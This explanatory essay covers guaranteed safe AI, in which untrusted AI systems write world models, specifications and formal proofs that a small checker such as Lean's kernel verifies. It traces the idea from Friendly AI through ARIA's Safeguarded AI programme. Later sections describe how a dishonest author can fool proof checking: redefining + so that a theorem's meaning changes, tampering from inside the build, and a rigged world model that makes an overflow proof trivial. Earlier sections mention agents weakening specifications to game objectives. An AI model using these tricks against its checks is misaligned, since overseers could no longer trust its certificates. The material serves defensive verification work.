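# Relying on advanced AI to write its own world models and safety proofs

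## The proposal and a small worked example

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that try to provide a quantitative guarantee that an AI system will behave safely. The strongest form of guarantee is a mathematical proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), after noticing that several research programmes had converged on much the same design.

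Friendly AI is an older ambition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, used the term for an advanced AI whose good goals its designers understand, and ideally have proved stable, before they switch it on. The designers themselves have to work out which goals the AI should have and why it will keep them, and then find the proof, which is hard when the AI may be smarter than they are.

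In the newer plan, which Dalrymple and colleagues themselves called underexplored in 2024, an AI system writes the design and also the proof that the design is safe, and a program short enough for people to read checks whether the proof is valid. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose a version in which AI may write the code and the proof but never the program that checks the proof. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that such a proof holds whatever the alignment of the system that produced it. The AI system is called "untrusted", even if it is not hostile, because people use its output only after a check that does not depend on its honesty or competence.

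The proofs in question are formal proofs. A proof in a mathematics journal skips routine steps and relies on expert readers to fill them in. In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so a program can check it without understanding the subject. People write formal proofs with proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light, which Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, describes as interactive software for preparing proof scripts that a computer can verify from the rules of logic and the axioms. A small piece of code in the assistant, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, few enough for a person to check by hand. A fault in the kernel would be serious, but faults in the rest of the software,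 including any AI system that suggests proof steps, mostly waste time, because nothing counts as proved until the kernel has accepted it.

### World model, specification, certificate

Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies evidence, called a certificate, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Others can audit this certificate.

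Their definition sets a condition for each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, which can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as the computation continues. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

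An appendix to the paper puts this in symbols. The AI system is a policy π, a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed safe AI system is the four together, ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided that V's output for (π, m) lies in some permissible set. The definition puts no condition on where π came from, so π could be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

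The paper leaves largely open who writes the parts. Engineers can write a world model by hand, as they already do for aircraft controllers. For messier environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models write it as probabilistic programs (programs that include random choices and so describe a range of possible futures) and that human experts in the domain audit the result. A causal model that experts have fully audited is at level 3 on the paper's 0-to-5 scale for world models. For specifications, the paper's options include rules that people write themselves and larger rules that an AI system assembles from human-audited parts. Tegmark and Omohundro are stricter and want people to write the specification, with AI helping to spot what it leaves out.

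The certificate is the only part that people don't have to read. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. They reserve level 10 for proofs concise enough for humans to follow, but say level 9 is sufficient for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the simple program that checks them.

Some researchers already divide the work this way for software. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a system in which AI agents write every theory, proof and line of code, while a human decides what to build and reviews the specifications but not the generated code or proofs. Philipp assumes that any agent may make mistakes or game its objective, for instance by weakening a specification until it becomes trivial, so the system blocks the implementing agents from editing a specification once reviewers have approved it. Philipp acknowledges that this does not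 help if the specification was already wrong when the reviewers approved it. The developers of *Keel* (2026), a proof checker for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, take a similar approach on a smaller scale. They used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the proofs but do not rely on either for correctness, because Lean checks every proof.

### Finding against checking

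This approach is useful only if checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. Factoring is a familiar example of that gap. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 6,895,601 takes nearly 300 divisions if you try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). Checking that 1,931 and 3,571 work takes one multiplication, no matter who supplied them or how that person found them.

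The gap grows quickly with size. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, found the two factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old public challenge. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the search used a known algorithm and the equivalent of about 4,900 days of work on a single graphics processor. Lu put the equivalent cost at roughly $414,000. A laptop can check the answer in well under a second by multiplying the two factors.

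Nobody has proved that factoring has to be hard. In late November 2026 there were rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had a fast method, though *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) noted that neither company had made one public. A fast method would do a lot of damage to cryptography, but it wouldn't weaken the point about proofs. The plan needs answers to be easy to check, and it would benefit if they also became easy to find.

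Formal proofs are also much harder to find than to check. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100. A checker has to read only one of them, once. Their example, a checker for the formal system Metamath, is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognize once it is in your hand.

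Instead of going through all the strings, a sensible prover (whatever does the searching) breaks the goal into smaller goals. If a search for a proof of length 2n has to go through 2^(2n) candidates, then two separate searches for halves of length n go through 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped in 2023 that language models would become good at choosing where to split. It is reasonable to let them choose because the checker rejects any proof with a gap in it, so a bad choice only wastes time.

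### A tank that must not overflow

A small example can show the whole scheme and still be checked by eye. The water in a tank must never be more than 10 m deep. An AI system has written the inlet's controller, which reads the water level once a minute. If the reading is at most 8 m, the controller may add up to 1 m over the next minute. Otherwise it adds nothing. Users draw off between 0 and 0.5 m a minute, and no one knows in advance how much. The level starts at 5 m.

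The level is now x, and over the next minute the controller adds u and the users take out d. The level a minute later is x + u − d, or zero if the tank runs dry. The world model is that equation with a starting level of 5, where d can take any value from 0 to 0.5. The specification is that x stays at or below 10. The controller is the policy, which keeps u between 0 and 1 when x is at most 8 and sets u = 0 otherwise.

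The certificate is a single claim, "the level never exceeds 9 m", and the checker tests it in four steps.

1. The start satisfies the claim, because 5 ≤ 9.
2. From a level of at most 8 m, the worst case is full inflow and no outflow, which gives at most 8 + 1 − 0 = 9.
3. From a level between 8 m and 9 m, the controller adds nothing, so the new level is x − d, which is no higher than x and therefore at most 9.
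4. The claim is strong enough for the specification, because 9 ≤ 10.

Steps 2 and 3 cover every level that the claim allows, so if the claim is true at one reading, it is true at the next. Since it is true at the start, it is true at every later reading. The water also cannot rise above 9 m between readings, because the controller adds at most 1 m in that minute. Programmers call this kind of claim an invariant.

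The four steps cover every pattern of use in every hour, which would be hard to match by testing. Suppose the users could take only 0 or 0.5 m each minute. An hour would then have 2^60 possible patterns, about a billion billion, and running them all would still leave the second hour untested.

Suppose the AI system had instead offered the certificate "the level never exceeds 8.5 m". That would pass steps 1 and 4 but fail step 2, because a level of 8 m can rise to 9 m in a minute. The claim is false because, with the inlet fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises from 5 m to 9 m in four minutes. If the controller instead kept filling up to 9.5 m, the water could reach 10.5 m, and no claim would pass all four steps.

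In this example, finding the claim is barely harder than checking it, and any ceiling from 9 m to 10 m would do. Real programs have thousands of interacting variables, and finding the right invariant often takes most of the effort. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, proves much automatically, but Tegmark and Omohundro note that users still have to supply invariants in complicated cases. Under the plan, the AI system would supply them.

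None of the four steps depends on who wrote the controller or on most of how it works. They use only the cap of 1 m and the cut-off at 8 m, so the proof would still hold if the controller chose its inflow below 8 m with a neural network that forecasts demand. The idea is older than its use in AI safety. In proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997, an untrusted producer of software has to supply a proof that the code meets the customer's safety policy, as *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) recounts.

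The tank also shows what the world model and the specification contribute. Without the equation for the water, the strongest theorem available is that the inlet stays shut above 8 m. Proving anything about flooding requires a world model. The specification is minimal, since a controller that never adds any water would also satisfy it but would soon leave users without water.

The theorem guarantees safety only if the equation describes the real tank. Rain that the model ignores, at 0.3 m a minute, would lift a tank standing at 9 m over the limit in under four minutes, and the certificate would still be valid. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the chance of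 an unmodelled event is one in a million per minute, the guaranteed probability over a year of 525,600 minutes is about 59 per cent. At one in a billion it is about 99.95 per cent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from errors in the model, which in the full plan may also have been written by an AI system.

If people don't trust an AI system enough to run its controller unchecked, they seem to have no better reason to trust its description of the water or its wording of the limit, and a proof checker doesn't test either one. It is an open question whether human review and outside evidence can adequately check both without relying on AI systems as capable as the one they distrust.

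## How AI-written proofs came to replace human-proven Friendly AI

The early Friendly AI writers expected people to finish the theory before an AI system that could describe the world existed, so they did not have to decide whether to trust its description. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would need. He also expected a capable AI to rewrite its own code, so proof became important.

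### What people were to prove

A common objection was that Friendly AI is impossible, because an AI that can edit its source code can delete any constraint its designers put there. Yudkowsky replied that being able to change your goals doesn't give you a reason to. Someone who doesn't want people to be murdered would refuse a pill that made them enjoy murder. Yudkowsky was more worried that the AI might make a mistake while editing itself and end up with goals that neither it nor its designers wanted.

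Yudkowsky's model for avoiding such mistakes was chip design. Nobody can patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it ships, so engineers in the mid-2000s proved designs correct first. An engineer chose each intermediate lemma, a theorem prover worked out the formal steps in between, and a simple program checked every step. A program can check a proof of ten billion steps as reliably as a proof of ten, whereas a person would probably miss an error in the longer one. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might combine the engineer's inventiveness with the program's reliability and prove that each change to itself was correct before making it.

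By about 2006, Friendly AI already included AI-written proofs and a small proof checker. People still had to supply the first design and a theory of why that design would keep using such proofs to preserve its goals.

Ordinary good judgement would not be reliable enough because the AI would make so many changes. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, an AI that makes a million changes has only about a 37 per cent chance of keeping them intact.

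Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to formalise this mathematically. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models an agent that approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating tile. In the simplest version, the agent accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the change is safe. Trusting a later agent then means being able to prove formally that its conclusions will be true, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains. Löb's theorem blocks the most direct way of doing this, because a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent cannot establish that a successor using the same system will reason correctly.

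In its research agenda over the next two years, MIRI called the wider problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The problem is how an agent can justify trusting a successor smarter than itself when it cannot predict what the successor will do.

These theorems were about idealised agents, not programs that people were running. In 2016 an outside reviewer for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy assessed a related paper that implemented some of this reasoning in the proof assistant HOL. The reviewer noted that the paper was motivated by self-updating programs but contained no worked example of one, and warned that the approach could fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict.

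In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky (2008) complained that the head of a corporate project to build general AI was writing code before looking for a theory precise enough to permit stable self-improvement. He did not think such people were dangerous individually, but he thought the field as a whole might reach AI by sharing partial successes and accumulating hacks, with about as much control over the result as natural selection had over the human mind.

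With this order of work, researchers had no AI to delegate to. No program in 2008 could do research in mathematical logic, and an AI that could would already have been the kind of system whose goals the theory was meant to settle in advance.

Some readers who commented under Yudkowsky's post had doubts about the proof itself. One was reassured that Yudkowsky would not build anything until he had a formal proof of safety, but conceded that a proof would not be a sure guarantee. Another thought Yudkowsky was more likely to convince himself that he had a proof than to have one, and that even a good proof might not hold in the real world, which could differ from the one it describes. So people had noticed the problem of the unmodelled rain falling into the tank by 2008. According to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a forum post from when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, a project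 with no friendliness requirement would also probably finish before a provably friendly one.

### Handing over the proofs

By the early 2020s, programs were finding formal proofs on their own. Tegmark and Omohundro note that OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020, and that a system from Meta proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. Most of those theorems are far easier than anything an AI safety proof would need, but the trend made it reasonable to ask whether people had to find the proofs at all.

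The computer scientist Christian Szegedy proposed in 2020 that an AI system could learn to reason by translating the existing mathematical literature into formal language, a process now called autoformalization. Dalrymple and colleagues adapted his proposal into a training loop that could produce the prover for guaranteed safe AI.

1. Language models extract statements and definitions from papers and textbooks and translate them into formal language. To get started, they learn from a small stock of translations that people have verified, and from checking that a statement survives translation into formal language and back.
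2. A second model, the prover, tries to prove the translated statements, sometimes with the informal proof as a guide.
3. When the proof checker accepts a proof, the prover trains on it.
4. If the proved statement also helps to prove other statements, as the informal original did, the translator trains on it as a correct translation.

This leaves much more to the AI than Friendly AI did. The AI writes both the formal statements and the proofs, while people supply the literature and keep the checker. The fourth step can let mistakes through, because a statement can be provable and useful without meaning quite the same thing as the original.

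Dalrymple and colleagues also explain why they think this work is safe to delegate. Their prover would interact only with a theorem-proving program and could only add to a library of formal facts. It would train on mathematics and computer science, so it would know little else about the world. They think such a system could automate much of the work at a near-expert level without reaching ASL-4, the level on Anthropic's danger scale that roughly means human-level ability or beyond. They hoped that making the prover very good at one thing would avoid the old problem that any system able to do the research would itself be dangerous.

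Dalrymple had already sketched a larger plan in 2022, the Open Agency Architecture. AI systems short of superhuman ability would help people build a detailed formal model of the world, and people would say which futures they could accept. An AI system would have to be proved safe against both the model and those limits before it acted. Dalrymple credits Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model with the underlying idea of building a safe AI system from interacting parts and separating the tasks of specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

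Tegmark and Omohundro set out the division of labour more explicitly in 2023. They list four jobs: discovering the algorithms and knowledge a system needs, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. People had traditionally done all four, but machine learning was already better than people at the first for tasks such as translation. They wanted AI to write the code and the proof as well, but not the specification.

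They also expected the finished system to be ordinary code rather than a neural network. They thought the inner workings of language models were too messy to verify easily, and that the advantage of neural networks lies in learning, which is finished by the time a system runs. An AI would therefore learn how to do the task, and then it or another AI would turn what it had learned into code with a proof attached.

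They admit that this could come too late. An AI may need at least human-level general intelligence to turn all its own tacit knowledge into code, and some researchers think that by the time such systems exist it will be too late to control them. They propose instead that another AI study the network from outside and extract its algorithm. Tegmark has since conjectured that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. If he is right, the method will work better as AI systems become more dangerous, but it may still not improve soon enough.

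The joint 2024 paper grew out of a discovery by Dalrymple, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, that their agendas were similar. It gives AI a larger role than Tegmark and Omohundro did. Besides writing the world model, AI systems may propose new specifications, criticise old ones, or find cases where two candidate specifications disagree.

One of the paper's examples is replacing insecure old software. An AI would read the existing code, infer what it was meant to do, and write a new version proved to do that, with the software's users helping to refine the specification. This would save an enormous amount of human work, but old code contains bugs, and the users would have to notice if the AI mistook a bug for intended behavior.

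### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the UK government, funded the plan through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the first director. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's original thesis, published in early 2024, had an economic aim and a political one. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that lets an AI system's output through once a check has succeeded.

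The programme originally had three parts. The first would build the mathematical languages in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications and proofs. For the second, ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning capabilities the workflow needed, and required it to have strong governance and security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page records that up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. The third would apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

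ARIA cancelled the second part before choosing a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities ARIA was about to pay for would be developed anyway. By the time ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't just stop, Dalrymple had already decided he would probably select none of the teams.

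His evidence was fairly indirect. He cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, but these cover software tasks, and progress on those does not guarantee progress on proofs. He bet that the two skills would improve together. Others in the field had expected something similar. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, from August 2024, recommended preparing for powerful future tools rather than starting large projects with existing ones, since a job that took a software team a year might take an AI an afternoon two years later.

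ARIA then put more money into the tools themselves, which it will open-source so that AI companies can train their models on them. Dalrymple argued that a proof checker gives especially good training feedback. A model can sometimes game a set of tests by writing code that works only on those tests, but a checker that requires a proof covering every case is much harder to fool.

The decision also affected safety, which did not come up in the interview. The prover that Dalrymple and colleagues had described in 2024 was safe to delegate to partly because it knew little about the world. A frontier model trained on most of the internet knows a lot about the world, and companies give such models tools to act in it. If general models write the proofs, the checker still catches invalid ones, but the argument that the prover itself is harmless no longer applies. The call that ARIA cancelled had also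 set security standards for whoever built the prover.

In 2026 ARIA also redirected the applications, dropping the planned second round on physical systems such as energy networks but letting existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page from that period, the programme had meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. That plan depended on the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, which ARIA now considered false. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked with him on the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

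Ammann's thesis of May 2026 made the new direction official. Ammann moved the £18 million to tools and judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient instead. People's role also changes somewhat in this version. Teams of people and AI agents write world models and specifications together, and the agents produce more proofs than anyone could read. Trust then rests mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit those. ARIA is funding interfaces to help them, for instance by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

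The approach assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal work without anyone trusting them blindly. Ammann lists this among the open questions, and she says that how much the agents help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. An agent that writes subtly bad specifications, for example, would use up the auditors' time even if they caught every one.

Cybersecurity comes first because it has a precedent. HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, showed that formally verified software components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. But proof effort has always scaled badly with system size, and Ammann expects AI to change that. She also thinks the work is more urgent now that AI systems are getting better at attacking software. Dalrymple's favourite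 demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on.

ARIA's first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA has since opened a second call that accepts applications at any time, and it reviews them every quarter. Blue teams will work in eight-week sprints to build security-critical software and prove its main security properties under stated assumptions about the attacker. A central red team will attack each finished system to find what the proofs leave out, such as attacker abilities that the assumptions ruled out.

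This is a much smaller promise than the one made in 2024. A gatekeeper was supposed to constrain what a powerful AI system could do, while a proved firewall constrains what anyone, including an AI system, can do to one network. The firewall gives no assurance about how the AI that wrote it will behave elsewhere. But someone might be able to keep this smaller promise before the programme ends in late 2027.

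### How much of Friendly AI carried over

Little of the work on AI-written proofs descends directly from MIRI's work on Friendly AI. Tegmark and Omohundro trace their approach to a 2018 talk by Tegmark and a 2013 paper by Omohundro, and build on Necula's proof-carrying code. Dalrymple and colleagues name seven research programmes as central examples of guaranteed safe AI, none of them MIRI's. They cite Yudkowsky's 2001 work only among the early warnings that advanced AI could be dangerous. They draw more clearly on MIRI for a few proposed safety conditions, citing, for example, a 2015 paper led by Nate Soares on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to accept correction.

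Omohundro is the most obvious personal link. In 2008 Yudkowsky named him as one of the few people at conferences on general AI who seemed to be on the level of the field's leading names. Omohundro later took quite a different position from MIRI, which had thought that new mathematics was the main thing missing. Replying to a critic in 2024, he insisted that he and his colleagues were proposing no new mathematics, and no new AI capabilities beyond further progress in theorem proving, writing proved software and autoformalization.

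The two groups' methods are more alike than the groups themselves. Both want proof because testing cannot cover every case, and both use a simple program to check proofs that are too long for people to read. Both also have the weakness that the commenter pointed out in 2008, though the later plan includes it in the calculation as a bound on how often the world model can be wrong.

The two kinds of proof have different aims. A Friendly AI proof was about the AI's goals and whether it would keep them as it modified itself. Guaranteed safe AI allows for a system whose goals nobody knows, as long as its behaviour meets the specification in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that such a system could run for a limited time, then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each new version would then need its own proof, so nobody would need a theorem covering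 all future versions. But this works only if whoever controls the renewal can still refuse it, whereas the Friendly AI proof was meant to cover a system that nobody could stop.

The newer plan replaced the older one mainly as a way to get proofs about AI systems soon. It did not answer the older question, which some people are still working on by hand. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to tiling with agents that maximise expected utility instead of requiring a proof for each action, and sketches basic results on when such agents keep their properties over time.

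## What a proof accepted by a small checker certifies

Friendly AI and guaranteed safe AI both depend on a short program that can check a proof nobody has read. Such programs predate both ideas. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began thinking about a formal checker for mathematics around 1967, and he designed the language Automath the following year. *Characteristics of de Bruijn’s early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls Automath the first working theorem prover.

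### Automath and LCF

An Automath text is a "book" made up of short lines. Each line states an assumption, defines something, or introduces an axiom or an undefined notion, and the checking program accepts it only if it is correct given the lines above it. L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated the whole of Edmund Landau's introductory textbook on the foundations of analysis into Automath, and the program checked all of it. Only 26 lines of the translation introduced something without a definition or a proof, so a sceptic could read those lines to see what the translation took for granted.

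De Bruijn's *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* compares an automatic prover to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose the topics, and a checker to a student, who has to digest whatever comes but always can. Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* points out that no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, but a program can decide whether a given formal text is a proof of a given statement. Because the rules of logic are few, this program can be short even if the proof takes up several megabytes, and anyone who doubts the result can run their own checker. Barendregt and Wiedijk say a proof assistant meets the "de Bruijn criterion" if a small program can independently check its proofs.

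An independent checker needs the whole proof, and storing whole proofs used to strain computer memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that this was a problem in 1972 for Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF, which ran on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. In the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems and discarded the proof steps.

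Milner then needed another way to ensure that every stored theorem had been proved. He made "theorem" a data type in the programming language and let only the axioms and the rules of inference produce values of that type. One such rule is a function that takes the theorems A and "A implies B" and returns the theorem B. Other parts of the software, however badly written, can call these functions but cannot make a theorem any other way, because the type checker rejects code that would do so. HOL Light and Isabelle still work this way.

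The LCF design gives an outsider no finished proof to check, so the outsider has to trust the kernel. That is a drawback if an AI system wrote the proof, because a customer may want to check it with software that the AI's developer had no part in. Lean does store its proofs, so it can meet the de Bruijn criterion. According to Lean's developers, the programming-languages group SIGPLAN called it, in a 2025 award, the de facto choice for AI systems that do mathematical reasoning.

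### One theorem from source text to kernel

The last step of the tank certificate was that a level of at most 9 m is also at most 10 m. If the level is in whole metres, a person or an AI system could write this step in Lean as follows.

```
theorem within_limit (x : Nat) (h : x ≤ 9) : x ≤ 10 :=
  Nat.le_succ_of_le h
```

The first line is the statement that a natural number x is at most 10, under the assumption h that x is at most 9. The second line is the proof, which applies a library theorem to h, that if n ≤ m then n ≤ m + 1.

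A lot is missing from this text. The proof doesn't mention n or m, and the symbol ≤ has different meanings for whole numbers, real numbers and sets. A large component of Lean called the elaborator fills the gaps. It works out that ≤ is the comparison of natural numbers here, that n is x and that m is 9, and it produces a complete proof term:

```
fun (x : Nat) (h : x ≤ 9) => @Nat.le_succ_of_le x 9 h
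```

The term is a function. Given a number x and a proof that x ≤ 9, it returns a proof that x ≤ 10. In Automath, de Bruijn already treated a proof as an object and the statement it proves as the object's type. Just as 3 has the type "natural number", h has the type "proof that x ≤ 9". To check a proof, the kernel checks in four steps that an expression has the type its author claims.

1. It looks up the library theorem, which it has already checked, and puts in x for n and 9 for m. The theorem now needs a proof of x ≤ 9 and gives a proof of x ≤ 9 + 1.
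2. It confirms that h has the type x ≤ 9.
3. It compares x ≤ 9 + 1, which the term proves, with x ≤ 10, which the first line claims. The two expressions differ, so the kernel calculates 9 + 1 and gets 10.
4. It accepts the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

If the author had claimed x ≤ 8 with the same term, the kernel would have compared 10 with 8 and rejected the proof.

Lean's kernel is longer than HOL Light's partly because it has to do calculations such as 9 + 1. The underlying rule, which Barendregt and Wiedijk call the Poincaré Principle, is that certain equations need no proof because an algorithm can check them. They admit that this rule makes it somewhat harder to keep the checker simple. Comparing two expressions can also take a long time. Geuvers and Nederpelt report that Automath's program sometimes had considerable trouble with such comparisons, and that people then helped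 by adding an extra lemma or definition.

An author can also leave the second line to a tactic, a program that searches for a proof. The grind tactic, for example, combines several methods from automatic solvers. Ammkrn notes in *Type Checking in Lean 4* that nobody has to trust a tactic, however complex, because it must still produce a proof term for the kernel to check.

The command `#print axioms within_limit` lists the axioms that the proof uses, directly or through other theorems. This proof uses none. Most mathematics in Lean uses at least one of three standard axioms: that equivalent statements are equal, that one can pick an element from anything non-empty, and a rule for treating related objects as equal.

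Any other name on the list is worth checking. The name `sorryAx` means that someone left a gap in the proof or in a theorem it relies on. A reader can miss such gaps in the editor, which puts a blue double check mark beside a finished theorem even if it depends on an unfinished one, according to Lean's reference manual. Authors can also declare new axioms. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, estimates that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

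### What acceptance establishes

When the kernel accepts `within_limit`, we know that this formal statement follows, in Lean's logic, from the listed axioms and the definitions in the libraries, provided that the software and hardware that did the checking worked. Everything that has to be right for the result to mean what people take it to mean is the trusted base. For a Lean theorem it contains:

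- Lean's logic and the listed axioms. If they contradicted one another, every statement would have a proof.
- The kernel. The official one is a C++ program.
- The compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, the operating system and the processor. De Bruijn worried about all of these and did not see how anyone could get an absolute guarantee, though he thought computers superior to people at mechanical checking in every respect.
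- The parser and elaborator, where they process the statement. If they misread the proof, the kernel gets a bad term and rejects it. If they misread the statement, the kernel checks the wrong claim.
- The library definitions that the statement uses, here those of natural numbers and ≤.

The trusted base grows if the theorem is about a program that people will run. A proof about the program's source code requires trusting only the kernel, but as Ammkrn notes, extending the result to the compiled program also requires trusting the compiler. SampCert, a Lean project whose code Amazon uses to protect privacy in data analysis, avoids Lean's compiler by extracting the code with a custom tool, which its developers then have to trust instead. Nobody has to trust the project's 12,000 lines of proof, because the kernel checks them.

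In a Lean proof, the kernel can also accept the result of a calculation done by compiled code. This is faster, but it also requires trusting the compiler and any hand-written replacements for slow functions. Since version 4.29, each such calculation appears in the proof's list of axioms.

### What acceptance leaves open

`within_limit` expresses the level in whole metres. A sensor that rounds down reports a depth of 10.9 m as 10 m, so the reading satisfies x ≤ 10 even though the water is almost a metre over the limit. The kernel cannot detect this because the statement does not include the sensor.

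The theorem also assumes that the level is at most 9 m. The rest of the tank certificate proves this bound, but only from further assumptions about the inlet and the users. Eventually someone has to compare those assumptions with the real tank. A theorem's assumptions can even contradict each other, for example if they put the level both below 5 m and above 6 m. Any conclusion follows from such assumptions, including that the tank never overflows.

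Definitions can go wrong in a similar way. If the author defined a safe tank as one with its inlet shut, a proof that the tank always returns to a safe state would not show that it never floods.

Paulson thinks such errors are less of a worry in pure mathematics, where the definitions usually already exist, than in real-world problems, where a formal definition never matches the world exactly. He complains in particular that people writing computer security proofs have often chosen models that favour the result they wanted. He recommends readable proofs, partly because a reader may notice a wrong definition when the steps don't go as expected. If no one reads the proofs that AI systems write, people lose this check and have to examine the definitions more closely.

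### When the author may be cheating

Lean's manual distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, describes a trick that needs no kernel bug. A line above the theorem redefines + on natural numbers as multiplication. The theorem still appears on the screen as 1 + 0 = 0, but it now means 1 × 0 = 0, which is easy to prove. Printing the axioms does not expose the trick, and neither does lean4checker, which reruns stored proofs through the kernel, because the proof is valid under the new definition. Rute asked for an official tool that would check exported proofs, track their axioms and compare each theorem with a reference statement written by someone else.

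Lean's developers had such a tool, Comparator, by October 2025. The user writes a trusted "challenge" file containing the statement without its proof. The untrusted author supplies a "solution" file containing the same statement and a proof. Comparator's documentation describes the next steps.

1. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files the code can change. Building a Lean file can run arbitrary code, so a malicious solution could otherwise tamper with the challenge file or with Lean itself.
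2. It exports the theorems and proofs as data. It avoids loading Lean's own compiled files, because an attacker could craft one that corrupts the program loading it.
3. It compares the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, with the challenge. Rute's altered + would fail here.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda, an independently developed kernel written in Rust.

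According to Lean's manual, the user must still trust the logic, Comparator's code, and the sandbox, and must assume that the challenge file is correct and that no bug affects every kernel used. The user must also not have compiled the solution beforehand, since that could have let it tamper with the challenge. The recommended command includes a workaround for a known sandbox vulnerability that a later version of Linux should fix. Checking a proof from a dishonest author therefore requires trusting more software than checking one from an honest author, including an operating system that can contain hostile code.

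Comparator is also weaker when the challenge leaves a definition for the author to fill in. Suppose the challenge asks for a statement S and a proof that S is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem. The user wants S to be "true" or "false", but the author can define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Lean's documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the author supplies a definition.

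An AI system that writes a world model supplies a definition of this kind. It could describe a tank whose users always draw off more water than the inlet adds, then correctly prove that the tank never overflows. Comparator would accept the proof. It was designed for cases where a trusted party has already written the statement, which often won't be true in guaranteed safe AI.

### Solvers that answer yes or no

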